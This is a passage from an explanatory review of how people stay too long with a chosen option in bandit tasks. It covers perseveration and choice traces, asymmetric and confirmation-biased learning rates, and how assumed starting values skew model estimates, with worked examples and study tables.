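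They created the impression by showing people one option more often than the other before letting them choose freely. In a later experiment with the same design, people saw 12 draws from one bag and four from another, and three-quarters of the balls from each bag were the same colour. Although the proportions were equal, people tended to associate the bag they had seen more often with the more common colour. If that colour then earned points, they initially preferred that bag.

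Harris and colleagues found that the preference lasted when 75% of outcomes were positive. When only 25% were positive, people sampled the options more evenly and corrected their mistake. Frequent success therefore discouraged people from exploring the alternative. But the options were identical, so those who stayed with their favourite lost nothing.

Harris, Aarts and colleagues (2023), in *Missing out by pursuing rewarding outcomes*, removed that limitation by making the less familiar option better. Dolan (2024), in *How first impressions can trap us into making suboptimal decisions*, describes their two experiments, each with 100 participants who made 83 free choices. In the first, participants chose between a familiar bag that gave a reward 75% of the time and a less familiar one that did so 80% of the time. People who initially thought the familiar bag was better continued to choose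 it more often, while those who didn't were more likely to switch to the other bag.

But a difference of five percentage points is hard to detect. Even someone who split 83 choices evenly between the bags would have roughly a 30% chance of seeing the worse one do better. Limited evidence could therefore understandably lead people to stay with the familiar bag.

The second experiment is more convincing because the familiar bag gave a reward only 67% of the time, against 80% for the other. Someone who sampled both evenly would have about a 9% chance of seeing the worse bag do better. Participants learned which bag was better, but Harris told Dolan that they took a very long time. Many who started with the wrong preference still had not reached the best pattern of choice by the end.

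Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, asked whether a false impression persists equally when people pursue gains and when they avoid losses. They again used two identical bags and gave people 84 free choices. In one experiment, 300 participants gained either 10 points or nothing from each ball. In the other, 301 participants lost either 10 points or nothing.

The table shows how many percentage points more likely people thought they were, on average, to draw the common colour from the bag they had seen more often. The true difference was zero, so these estimates measure bias.

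| Experiment | Better outcome | Before free choice | After free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Frequent | 10 | 4 |
| Gains | Infrequent | 13 | 2 |
| Losses | Frequent | 9 | 7 |
| Losses | Infrequent | 14 | 1 |

At the end, only the group that usually avoided losses had a statistically significant bias. Vanlooy and colleagues conclude that false impressions may last longer when people are trying to avoid harm. The evidence for this is weak, since that group's average bias of 7 points was not much larger than the 4 points that remained when gains were frequent. People's choices at the end also did not differ reliably between groups in either experiment. The results do show that frequent good outcomes are not always enough to make a first impression last.

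The effect also occurs without money. Kasper, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *On the role of exploitation and exploration strategies in the maintenance*, led 203 people to believe wrongly that one of two equally good options was better, then let them sample both without financial rewards. People told to optimise tended to keep sampling their favourite, and their initial bias persisted. Those told to rule out alternatives explored the option they thought was worse.

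*Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports a similar tendency in a visual task where people chose between two patches and then looked at both again freely. They spent longer looking at the patch they had chosen, especially if they were confident. The more their looking favoured that patch, the less likely they were to change their minds afterwards. People can therefore collect one-sided evidence even when looking at the alternative would not mean giving up a reward.

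### Seeing what the other option would have paid

The hot stove effect depends on people learning nothing about the options they avoid. If the visitor who had one bad meal at the new restaurant could find out how good later meals there were, their estimate would rise towards 7 without another visit. Giving people feedback on the options they didn't choose therefore directly tests the explanation.

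In their later BeanFest experiments, Fazio and colleagues tried several ways of making players more willing to eat beans. Players still learned about bad beans better than good ones unless the experimenters also showed them the effects of the beans they avoided. Rich and Gureckis likewise found that people who saw only the results of their own choices mostly relied on one of two features, while those who saw every result mostly used both. So missing feedback was an important cause of the false beliefs in both tasks.

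Such feedback should help less with reliance on small samples. In Rare Treasures, a student who saw the results of every unpressed key would still see a loss nine times out of ten. A student who recalled only five of those results would have a 59% chance of recalling no treasures.

More information can make choices worse when one option gives a larger immediate reward but reduces later rewards. *You don't want to know what you're missing* examines such tasks, where seeing the larger immediate reward can tempt people away from the better long-term option.

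In an ordinary bandit task, full feedback also removes any reason to explore, so nobody who receives it can underexplore.

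## How does perseveration keep people on a chosen option?

Perseveration, also called stickiness, choice perseverance or inertia, is a tendency to repeat past choices regardless of their outcomes. It can keep people on an option even when they know that another is better. By contrast, someone who avoids a good restaurant after one bad meal is acting on a false belief, which better information could correct. Researchers model perseveration by adding a term to the softmax rule that depends only on the person's past choices.

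### A bonus for the last choice

The simplest version, called first-order perseveration, looks back one trial. With two arms, the rule becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B) − φ(L_A − L_B)))

where L is 1 for the arm the person chose last and 0 for the other. The weight φ sets the strength of the tendency. It multiplies the odds of repeating the last choice by exp(φ), so a φ of 1 makes those odds 2.7 times as high, whatever the last choice paid.

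The person in the earlier example values arm A at 0.6 and arm B at 0.5, then gets nothing from A twice, so their estimate of A falls to 0.42 and then 0.29. With β = 5 and no perseveration, this person has a 40% chance of choosing A again after the first failure and a 26% chance after the second. With perseveration at φ = 1, the chances rise to 65% and 49%. Perseveration therefore makes three choices of A in a row, which looked odd for someone guided by value, about three times as likely.

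### The choice trace

A first-order bonus is the same for someone who has chosen A fifty times in a row as for someone who has chosen it once. To let the tendency build up, researchers replace L with a choice trace C, a running record of recent choices for each arm. After every trial,

C ← C + τ(1 − C) for the arm the person chose

C ← C + τ(0 − C) for every other arm

This is the value-learning formula from earlier with choices in place of rewards. Each trace starts at 0, rises towards 1 while the person keeps choosing its arm, and falls back towards 0 when they choose something else. The rate τ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the trace changes. When τ = 1, the trace depends only on the last choice, as in the first-order form.

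Suppose a person values their habitual option at 0.5 and the other at 0.6, with β = 5. Without perseveration, they choose the habitual option about 38% of the time. If the habitual option's trace is 0.9, the other's is 0.1 and φ = 1, the exponent changes by 1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8 in the habitual option's favour, and they choose it about 57% of the time. They still value the other option more, but with these traces they choose the habitual one more often than not whenever the difference in value is less than 0.8/5 = 0.16.

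The value of τ matters most once the person breaks the habit. Suppose they try the other option once and get exactly the reward they expected, so neither value estimate changes. The table shows how likely they are to return to the habitual option on the next trial.

| τ | Trace after one choice | Trace after five in a row | Chance of going back after one switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 53% |
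| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 35% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 18% |

When τ is low, the choice trace changes slowly and favours one particular option over many trials, so a person who switches once tends to go back. When τ = 1 (first-order perseveration), the bonus moves to the new option immediately, so the person tends to stay there. First-order perseveration therefore discourages switching away from whichever option was chosen last.

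A high φ and a high inverse temperature (β) can both make people look consistent, but they have opposite effects when the habitual option is the worse one. If the habitual option were the better one, at 0.6 against 0.5, the same traces with φ = 1 would raise the chance of choosing it from 62% to 79%, and so would raising β from 5 to 13 without perseveration. If it were the worse one, φ = 1 would raise the chance of choosing it from 38% to 57%, while a β of 13 would cut it to 21%. Only choices made after the better option has become the worse one can therefore distinguish the two parameters.

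### From monkeys to a model of habit

Models of this kind draw heavily on animal research. Lau and Glimcher (2005), in *Dynamic Response‐by‐Response Models of Matching Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*, analysed how two monkeys' choices depended on past rewards and, separately, on past choices. The monkeys tended to return to rewarded options but also to switch away from their last choice. Choosing an option can therefore decrease as well as increase the tendency to choose it again, and a negative φ would represent the decrease.

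Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig later based a theory of habit on a record of past choices. In their model, the strength of a habit is an average of past choices that gives more weight to recent ones, which is the same quantity as the choice trace. The average does not include reward, whereas a common view holds that habits come from learning from reward. In a related chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that early psychologists such as Edward Thorndike and William James thought habits formed through repetition alone.

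A person with such a habit may have started choosing an option because it gave high rewards. The habit continues after the rewards fall, because repeating the choice is enough to keep the trace high.

### How strongly people perseverate

In *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024) fitted 21 models to the 300 choices that each of 31 men made in a four-armed restless bandit. The best model combined a choice trace with a bonus for uncertain arms, so the men seem to have perseverated and explored at the same time.

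In this model, the perseveration bonus is in the same units as the payoffs, which drifted around 50 points. The model adds the bonus to the arm's value before multiplying by β, so its effect on choice is β times the bonus. The median bonus for an arm with a full trace was 9.7 points, with individual estimates from −4.0 to 22.6. The median τ was 0.57, which means that the last two choices account for about four-fifths of the trace. The estimates of τ are unreliable, however. When Tuzsus and colleagues fitted the model to simulated people with known parameters, the true and estimated values of τ correlated at only 0.49.

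The median perseveration bonus, 9.7 points, is large compared with the bonus for uncertainty. For a person with the median estimates, an arm they have ignored for ten trials gains roughly 4 points over an arm they have chosen throughout, and they would have to ignore it for more than 60 trials to cancel the perseveration bonus. This person values information about neglected arms, but habit usually keeps them on the current arm until they have neglected another for a long time or the current arm's payoffs fall.

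In a larger study, *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration*, Brands, Knauth and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether perseveration depends on choices from more than one trial back. They had 63 people play a 300-trial restless bandit on two days. On one day, participants drank orange juice with 2 grams of tyrosine, an amino acid the body uses to make dopamine and noradrenaline, and on the other they drank a placebo. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which drink was which. Participants switched arms on about 30% of trials. Each of their previous four choices helped predict the next one, even after accounting for the rewards from those choices.

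Brands and colleagues then compared two models that were identical except that one had a choice trace and the other had a first-order bonus. They used a logarithmic score to measure how well each model predicted choices left out of the fitting.

| Session | Advantage of the choice trace | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 168.9 | 36.3 |
| Tyrosine | 102.2 | 20.4 |

Both differences are more than four times their standard errors, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance, but it is modest. Across about 18,900 choices in the placebo sessions, the choice-trace model gave the option people chose a probability that was on average about 1% higher, in relative terms, than the first-order model did. The last choice already contains most of the information that a choice trace captures. Removing the exploration bonus from the choice-trace model worsened the fit far more, by 691 points in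 the placebo sessions.

The choice-trace model becomes the first-order model when τ is set to 1. This extra flexibility gave it little advantage when Brands and colleagues simulated first-order choosers, whose choices the two models predicted about equally well. The choice-trace model predicted choices better every time they simulated people with longer-lasting habits.

The effects of tyrosine show why a switching rate is a poor guide to perseveration. People switched about 2.4 percentage points less often after tyrosine, but their perseveration bonus in the choice-trace model fell by 1.85 points. In that model, they switched less because they followed value more closely and explored less. The first-order model showed no clear change in either perseveration or exploration. Brands and colleagues had not planned the choice-trace analysis, and the 95% interval for the fall in perseveration runs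 from 3.64 points almost to zero, so the drug's effect needs to be replicated. The evidence for the choice trace's advantage in both sessions is stronger.

Similar results come from other tasks. *Signatures of Perseveration* used a task with two successive choices per trial and found that including perseveration over several trials clearly improved the model in two independent datasets. In *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal*, Zühlsdorff, Verdejo-Román and colleagues (2023) studied 56 people who had to notice when the better of two pictures became the worse one. The best of their six models had one bonus for choosing the same picture again and another for choosing the same side of the screen again. Some of people's apparent attachment to an option may therefore be a habit of pressing the same button, unless the experimenter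 moves the options around.

### Repetition when no reward is at stake

In an ordinary bandit task, people mostly repeat choices that have paid well, so it is hard to rule out reward as the cause of the repetition. Alméras, Chambon and Wyart (2026), in *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off*, tested people with and without rewards for individual choices. People drew coloured shapes from two sources, each of which gave mostly blue or mostly orange. In one condition, they earned money for drawing a target colour. In another, they earned it only for saying at the end which colour a source mostly gave, and they did not know in advance which source they would be asked about. The best plan in that second condition was always to draw from the source they were less sure about.

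People repeated their last choice more than the other terms in the model predicted, and the size of this bias did not differ significantly between conditions. The first group had 27 people, and the result held in two more groups of 27 and 31. A desire for immediate reward therefore cannot fully explain why people repeat their choices.

Alméras and colleagues also found a more deliberate kind of repetition. When only the final answer counted, most people began by drawing several times from one source, until they were about 75% sure of its colour, and then turned to the other. This is less efficient than checking the more uncertain source each time, but people are still drawing in order to learn.

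Repetition may also save effort. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, people tended to return to the option they had last chosen, even after the analysis controlled for their uncertainty about each option, and they made these repeat choices slightly faster.

People do not always perseverate, and how much they do can depend on the situation. *Psychiatric symptoms influence reward‐seeking and loss‐avoidance decision‐making* (Suzuki, Yamashita and Katahira, 2021) had 1,900 people make 500 choices each among three options whose chances of paying changed over time. The best of eight models included a choice trace, but people on average preferred options they had not chosen recently. The models had no separate term for uncertainty, so curiosity about neglected options could have hidden a habit of repetition. Suzuki and colleagues say that ordinary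 bandit tasks cannot separate stronger repetition from weaker interest in unfamiliar options. *Self-relevance dynamically biases exploration and exploitation in value-based decisions* found that people perseverated more for themselves than for a friend when they could gain, but less when they could lose, so a person's φ may differ between situations.

### Pursuing an avatar that rarely smiles

In the studies so far, perseveration moderately influenced people who mostly chose well. Sugawara and Katahira (2022), in *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task*, looked for a case where it could keep people on a clearly worse option. They recruited adults who were romantically interested in women and analysed data from 148 of them, 129 of whom were men. Participants rated the attractiveness of 48 computer-drawn female avatars, then chose repeatedly between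 two they had rated about equally. Their goal was to make the avatars like them as much as possible. After each choice, the chosen avatar either smiled and spoke happily or looked disappointed and sounded bored.

Participants made 40 choices between the two avatars in each pair, without knowing how often each would react well. The first avatar they chose always reacted badly at first. After that, it reacted well 10% of the time in one kind of pair and 90% of the time in another. The alternative reacted well 50% of the time in both.

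Of the 148 participants, 68 chose the "hard-to-get" avatar, with the 10% rate, in at least half of the trials. They chose it 80% of the time on average, compared with 28% for the other 80. Both groups usually chose the avatar that reacted well in 90% of cases.

Simulations suggested that a person with a high φ can settle on the first avatar they pick before learning anything about the other. With β = 2 and τ = 0.5, a simulated person who picks an avatar once and gets a bad reaction has a trace of 0.5 for that avatar, and both avatars' values stay at 0, where they started. If φ = 1, the chance of choosing the same avatar again is 62%. If φ = 6, it is 95%, and after a second bad reaction it is 99%. With φ fixed at 1, no combination of inverse temperature and unequal learning rates that Sugawara and Katahira tried made simulated people choose the hard-to-get avatar more than half the time. With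 φ above 6 and τ above 0.2, simulated people chose it more than 70% of the time.

Sugawara and Katahira then fitted four models to participants' choices. In the table, a score closer to zero means a better fit.

| Model | Pursuers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | −51.9 | −53.8 |
| Unequal learning rates | −47.1 | −53.7 |
| Choice trace | −37.9 | −54.2 |
| Both | −38.2 | −54.1 |

Adding a choice trace greatly improved the fit for the pursuers, and adding unequal learning rates as well did not improve it further. The four models fitted everyone else's choices about equally well.

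Part of this result follows from how the researchers formed the groups. They defined pursuers as people who kept choosing an avatar that rarely reacted well, and a model with a term for repetition is bound to describe such people better than one without. The simulation is stronger evidence because it shows that high perseveration is sufficient to produce the behaviour. The two groups differed in φ only for pairs with a hard-to-get avatar, so the pursuers may not be especially habitual in general, though a habit is harder to detect when good reactions already give someone a reason to stay.

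Other motives could produce the same choices. Participants received the same payment however the avatars reacted, and some may have hoped that persistence would eventually win the avatar over, as it might with a real person. That would be a mistaken belief about how payoffs change, but it would appear as perseveration in the model. Pursuers also rated the hard-to-get avatar as more attractive after the task than before. Across all participants, the rise in an avatar's rating depended on how often they had chosen it, and the number of good reactions made no significant difference. If choosing an option makes people like it more, a habit that began without regard to value may later become a preference.

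### Why perseveration can raise or lower measured exploration

Perseveration lowers measured exploration when switching means trying a less-known option. Suppose two arms have equal values, but a person gives the less-known one an information bonus of 0.1. With β = 5, they choose it 62% of the time. If the better-known arm is also the habitual one, with traces of 0.9 and 0.1 and φ = 1, they choose the less-known arm only 43% of the time. A researcher who fitted a model without perseveration would infer an information bonus of −0.06 and wrongly conclude that the person avoids uncertainty.

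Tuzsus and colleagues report that leaving out perseveration can make estimates of directed exploration too low or even negative. They also report that adding a first-order perseveration bonus raised these estimates in an earlier analysis of the restless bandit.

Perseveration can also raise measured exploration. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* and other studies count every non-greedy choice as exploratory, including staying with an arm that no longer has the highest value. In the worked example with values of 0.5 and 0.6, perseveration raises the share of "exploratory" choices from 38% to 57%, although every additional one is a return to the familiar option.

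When the habitual arm is the better one, perseveration instead cuts non-greedy choices from 38% to 21%. With these numbers, perseveration lowers the overall share of non-greedy choices if the habitual arm is best more than about 55% of the time, and raises it otherwise. The same person could therefore seem to explore too little in a stable task, where a good arm stays good, and too much in a restless one, where the best arm keeps changing.

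## How do learning rates keep people on a chosen option?

People with no habit of repeating choices may still stay with an option too long because they misjudge its rewards. Their learning rates affect that judgement, as does the value they assign to an option before trying it. They then choose the option they estimate to be best, even if a correct reading of the same results would favour another.

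### Slow learning

Suppose someone values their usual option at 0.8 and the alternative at 0.5, and the usual option then stops giving rewards. Each failure multiplies the usual option's estimated value by 1 − α. The table shows how many failures in a row it takes for the usual option to look worse than the alternative.

| Learning rate | Failures needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5 |
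| 0.05 | 10 |

Slow learning can help or hurt, depending on whether payoffs change. A greedy person with a learning rate of 0.5 would leave an arm at its first failure, even if it reliably paid 80% of the time. *Learning environment-specific learning rates* simulated learners in environments with changing payoffs and in environments with stable ones. When payoffs changed, learners with higher learning rates tended to earn more, especially if their rates for bad outcomes were higher, probably because bad outcomes are the first sign that a good option has become worse. When payoffs were stable, learners with lower rates for bad outcomes tended to earn more.

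Slow learning does little at first to make a person settle on one of two new options. If both have a starting value of 0.5 and the person chooses one and gets a reward of 1, a learning rate of 0.05 raises that option's value only to 0.525. With β = 5, the person then has a 53% chance of choosing it again, compared with 78% at a learning rate of 0.5.

### Strong reactions to bad results

People may also learn at different rates from better-than-expected and worse-than-expected outcomes, which researchers call asymmetric learning. The update formula then has two learning rates, α⁺ for positive prediction errors and α⁻ for negative ones.

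A high α⁻ can keep people on a familiar option that seldom disappoints. If the familiar option always pays 0.6, and a new one starts with an estimate of 0.5 but pays nothing on its first trial, the new option's estimated value falls to 0.4 with α⁻ = 0.2 and to 0.2 with α⁻ = 0.6. With β = 5, the person then has a 27% chance of trying the new option again on each later choice in the first case, and a 12% chance in the second. A strong reaction to bad outcomes therefore adds to the hot stove effect. But if the familiar option often fails, a high α⁻ makes the person more likely to leave it.

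### Weak reactions to bad results

A low α⁻ keeps people on an option even after it fails. Suppose an option has a starting value of 0.5, pays once and then fails. With α⁺ = 0.3 and α⁻ = 0.1, the win raises its value to 0.65 and the failure lowers it to 0.585. With a rate of 0.2 for both, the value rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.48. If an untried alternative also started at 0.5, a person who always chose the higher-valued option would stay with the unequal rates but switch with the equal ones.

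More experience does not remove the overestimate. If an option pays 1 with probability p and otherwise pays 0, a win raises the estimate Q by α⁺(1 − Q) and a loss lowers it by α⁻Q. The estimate stops moving, on average, when the expected rise equals the expected fall:

α⁺p(1 − Q) = α⁻(1 − p)Q

Solving for Q gives its long-run average:

Q = α⁺p / (α⁺p + α⁻(1 − p))

For an option that pays half the time, learning rates of 0.3 after a reward and 0.1 after no reward give an average estimate of 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75. Only the ratio of the two rates affects this average. Their size determines how quickly the estimate approaches the average and how much it fluctuates afterwards.

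| True chance of paying | α⁺ = 0.3, α⁻ = 0.1 | Equal rates | α⁺ = 0.1, α⁻ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Even with unequal learning rates, someone who had tried two options many times would rank them correctly on average, because the better option has a higher long-run estimate. But people learn mainly about the option they choose. If the learning rate is 0.3 after a reward and 0.1 after no reward, the chosen option's estimate settles above an untried option's starting estimate of 0.5 as long as the chosen option gives a reward more than 25% of the time, compared with 50% if the rates are equal.

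### Low expectations of untried options

Even with equal learning rates, a low starting value can keep people on the first option that pays. Suppose a person values two untried options at 0, chooses one and wins. With a learning rate of 0.3, the chosen option's value rises to 0.3. Later failures shrink that value but never bring it back to 0, so a person who always picks the higher-valued option would never try the other one, however rarely the first one paid.

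Some randomness in choice weakens the effect without removing it. If both options start at 0.1, a win raises the chosen one to 0.37, and with β = 5 the person has a 79% chance of choosing it again. If both start at 0.9, a win raises the chosen one only to 0.93, and the chance of choosing it again is 54%. A failure lowers its value to 0.63 and the chance to 21%. People with high expectations are therefore quick to try the alternatives, while those with low expectations tend to keep the first option that turns out well. A low starting value is reasonable, though, if the person has reason to believe that most options are poor.

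### Evidence that people discount bad results

Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, tested for asymmetric learning with four pairs of symbols. Choosing a symbol won €0.50 either 25% or 75% of the time, and the pairs covered every combination of these two chances. Participants saw each pair 24 times and had to learn the chances from experience. In one experiment, 50 people won €0.50 or nothing on each choice, and in the other, 35 people won or lost €0.50.

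In both experiments, a model with two learning rates fitted people's choices better than a model with one. The average rates for better-than-expected and worse-than-expected outcomes were 0.36 and 0.22 in the first experiment, and 0.45 and 0.18 in the second. By the long-run formula, someone with the average rates from the second experiment would treat a symbol that won half the time as if it won 71% of the time.

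People differed widely around these averages. In the first experiment, the model with two rates fit 25 people better, and their average α⁻ was 0.04. For the other 25 it was 0.41. The two groups' rates for good outcomes did not differ significantly, so the first group differed mainly in almost ignoring bad outcomes. Learning rates this low are hard to measure precisely. In *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence*, the fitted rates for negative feedback were so small that the researchers could not recover them reliably from simulated data, and they added a version of the model with the rate set to zero.

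When both symbols won only 25% of the time, the people who discounted bad outcomes chose their preferred symbol on 73% of trials, compared with 62% for the others. This may be because, under the long-run formula, the first group's average learning rates (α⁺ = 0.27 and α⁻ = 0.04) make the value of a symbol that wins a quarter of the time drift up towards 0.69.

Lefebvre and colleagues call this overexploitation, but they did not compare people with an optimal policy. The two symbols were equally good, so staying with one did not reduce the expected reward. When one symbol was better, the two groups chose it about equally often. The group that discounted bad outcomes also chose less randomly, which by itself would strengthen a preference. This does not fully explain the group's preference, however, because the model with one learning rate predicted that the group would choose its preferred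 symbol 59% of the time, while the model with two rates predicted 69%.

### When people see what the other option paid

People might learn more from good outcomes because they are good, or because they confirm that the choice was right. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) separated these explanations by showing people the result of the option they had not chosen. If good outcomes carry more weight, people should learn more from a win than from a loss on either option. If people favour evidence for their choice, they should learn more from a loss than from a win on the unchosen option, since a loss suggests they were right to avoid it.

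Forty people each made 192 choices between two symbols, winning or losing a point each time. Twenty of them saw only the result of the symbol they chose, and the other 20 also saw the result of the symbol they didn't choose. In some pairs, both symbols won half the time. In others, one won 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the rest, one won 83% of the time and the other 17%, but these chances swapped after the first 12 of the pair's 24 trials.

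Both groups learned faster from better-than-expected outcomes for chosen options and from worse-than-expected outcomes for unchosen options. The best model needed only two learning rates, a higher one for outcomes that supported the choice and a lower one for outcomes that counted against it. This pattern is known as confirmation bias.

Suppose two options each pay half the time, and a person sees both results on every trial but keeps choosing the same option. If their learning rate is 0.3 for outcomes that support the choice and 0.1 for outcomes that don't, the chosen option's value approaches 0.75 and the unchosen option's approaches 0.25. With β = 5, the person would have a 92% chance of staying, even though the options are identical and the person has seen every result from both.

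After the symbols' chances of paying off swapped, people with a stronger bias chose the better symbol less often. The correlation was −0.66 among people who saw only the chosen symbol's result and −0.47 among those who saw both symbols' results. The second group misjudged the symbols despite having this information, so their slowness to switch was not underexploration. Feedback on the unchosen option can correct beliefs that come from missing evidence, as in BeanFest, but people may still give that feedback too little weight. Overall, people who saw both results chose the better symbol more often than those who saw only one.

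People's learning rates also did not rise in the pairs where payoffs swapped. In the group that saw both results, the average rate was lower for these pairs than for the stable pairs where one symbol was better, even though adapting to the swap required faster learning. Palminteri and colleagues suggest that people may not have noticed this, since nobody had told them to watch for changes and only a quarter of trials involved such pairs.

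### Free and forced choices

If the bias comes from having made a choice, it should disappear when someone else chooses. Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and others tested this in 2020 with about 100 people in four experiments, where people sometimes chose freely and sometimes had to take the option the experimenters picked. *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris, reports that people gave good outcomes more weight than bad ones after free choices but weighted both equally after forced choices.

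According to the study's abstract, reproduced in *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, the bias did not depend on whether rewards were common or rare, or on whether people chose by acting or by not acting. A habit of repeating the same movement therefore probably doesn't explain the bias.

These results suggest that someone who has to try an alternative would judge it fairly, but they might not learn much from it. In *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning*, Sidarus, Palminteri and Chambon (2019) found lower learning rates after instructed choices than after free ones. The rates were lower still when the instruction conflicted with the person's own values. So a person told to try an option they think is worse may change their mind least, even though this is when a new result would be most useful for correcting a false preference.

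It is also unclear whether choosing the option or controlling the information matters more. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* notes that Chambon and colleagues' participants could get information only from the outcomes of their choices. In its own task, looking longer at the chosen patch made people less likely to change their minds when they controlled the viewing time, but not when the experimenters did.

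### Evidence of stronger learning from bad results

Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, conclude that learning rates generally show this bias towards confirming outcomes across tasks and species. But some experiments have found the opposite. Gershman (2015), in *Do Learning Rates Adapt to the Distribution of Rewards?*, tested a theory that people should learn faster from bad outcomes when rewards are common and from good outcomes when rewards are rare. In his experiments, people mostly learned faster from bad outcomes, and the average reward made little difference.

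In 2012, Yael Niv and colleagues linked stronger learning from bad outcomes to risk aversion. *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* describes the task, in which 16 people chose among five symbols. One symbol always paid 20 cents, and another was equally likely to pay 40 cents or nothing. On some trials only one symbol appeared and people had to choose it, so they kept seeing results even from symbols they otherwise avoided. According to *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, people who were more averse to risk had higher learning rates for negative prediction errors relative to positive ones, and people who sought risk showed the opposite pattern.

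Under the long-run formula, someone with α⁺ = 0.2 and α⁻ = 0.3 would come to value the risky symbol at 40 × 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 16 cents, and so would prefer the sure 20 cents. The forced trials make it unlikely that this preference came from too little experience of the risky symbol. Faster learning from bad outcomes can therefore keep people on a safe option even if they regularly see what the risky one pays.

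Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that Niv's results differed from theirs because Niv's task involved Pavlovian conditioning, in which people learn to predict outcomes that don't depend on their actions. The forced trials resemble this kind of learning. But Chambon and colleagues' results imply that people should weight good and bad outcomes equally on those trials, so the lack of choice alone would not explain why anyone learned more from the bad ones.

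### How assumed starting values can create a bias

Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, argue that part of the disagreement comes from the starting values researchers assume. Lefebvre and colleagues set each symbol's starting value halfway between the two possible outcomes, as if people expected to win half the time. They did this because they had told participants that no symbol always gave the same outcome, and because participants had seen the task's average outcome during training. Other researchers have set the starting value to 0 for every kind of payoff.

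A wrong assumption about starting values can make equal learning rates look unequal. Suppose a person values two untried options at 0.1 each and learns at a rate of 0.2 from every outcome. A win raises the chosen option to 0.28, which is 0.18 above the other. A researcher who assumes that both options started at 0.5 needs a learning rate for wins of α⁺ = 0.36 to produce the same gap. If the first outcome is a loss, the chosen option falls to 0.08, only 0.02 below the other, and the researcher needs a learning rate for losses of α⁻ = 0.04. The person appears to learn nine times as fast from wins as from losses. If the true starting value were 0.9, the same assumption would make them appear to learn nine times as fast from losses as from wins.

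Later choices reduce this error but do not necessarily remove it. Ni and colleagues simulated 1,050 sets of choices by learners with known starting values and learning rates. When the true starting value was below 0.5, a model that assumed 0.5 overestimated α⁺ and underestimated α⁻. When it was above 0.5, the errors were reversed. In some cases, the estimates showed faster learning from good outcomes when the simulated learners learned faster from bad ones.

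Assuming a halfway starting value also changed the conclusions about real people. In the first of two experiments, 27 people made 32 choices between each pair of symbols, with separate pairs for winning and losing points. When Ni and colleagues assumed a halfway starting value, the learning rates for good and bad outcomes did not differ significantly for either gains or losses. The rate for bad outcomes was higher for both when they estimated each person's starting value instead. In the second experiment, 29 people chose between slot machines whose chances of paying drifted over 100 trials. With estimated starting values, the rate for bad outcomes was again higher, whether people could gain, lose or do either.

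In the first experiment, the average starting value for gains was only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. People with lower starting values stuck more closely to one symbol when both symbols won 75% of the time (a correlation of −0.60). This fits the idea that an early win can lead a pessimistic person to stay with the first option they try. But the starting values and the preferences both come from the same choices, so the correlation is not independent evidence. The correlation was also much weaker, and not significant, when both symbols won 25% of the time.

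Some groups can still show weak learning from bad outcomes when a model lets starting values vary. *Children are full of optimism, but those rose-tinted glasses are fading* used a model with an adjustable starting belief and still attributed children's strong optimism to reduced learning from bad outcomes. *Devaluation of Unchosen Options* proposes instead that optimism arises because people lower the value they give to options they don't choose.

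The assumed starting value affects the average direction of the bias more than it affects differences between people. In Ni and colleagues' first experiment, people's learning rates for gains correlated at 0.94 or more between the model with an assumed starting value and the model with an estimated one. Findings that compare people, such as the finding that more biased people perform worse after a reversal, may therefore be more secure than the claim that people in general learn more from good outcomes.

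A wrong starting value also cannot easily explain the confirmation bias that Palminteri and colleagues found with full feedback, where people see the results of both options. If someone learns from both results at the same rate, the shared starting value fades equally from both estimates and doesn't affect the difference between them. Under the softmax rule, choice depends only on that difference.

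Ni and colleagues estimated an average starting value of 0.009 in the drifting task with gains, which would mean that people expected almost never to win. Few people are likely to have believed this, so the parameter may reflect something else that makes people stay with an option. It could be perseveration, which none of the models included. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* shows that perseveration can also be mistaken for asymmetric learning.

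## Can perseveration and biased learning be told apart?

Researchers can partly tell perseveration and biased learning apart, but not reliably with the few hundred choices each participant usually makes. Both make people repeat choices, and some perseveration tends to show up as confirmation bias in the standard model for separating them.

### How habit passes for biased learning

Suppose a person learns at a rate of 0.3 from every result and has a first-order perseveration bonus of φ = 0.5. Two options each start with a value of 0.5, and β = 5. If the person chooses one and wins, its value rises to 0.65. This increase adds 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 in favour of the option and perseveration adds 0.5, so the person has a 78% chance of choosing it again. If the person loses instead, the option's value falls to 0.35. This decrease subtracts 0.75 and perseveration adds 0.5, so the chance of choosing it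 again is 44%.

A researcher who leaves out perseveration has to explain both figures with learning alone. To produce the 78%, a win must raise the option's value by 0.25, which requires a learning rate of 0.5. To produce the 44%, a loss can lower it by only 0.05, which requires a learning rate of 0.1. The person learns equally from both results but appears to learn five times as fast from wins as from losses.

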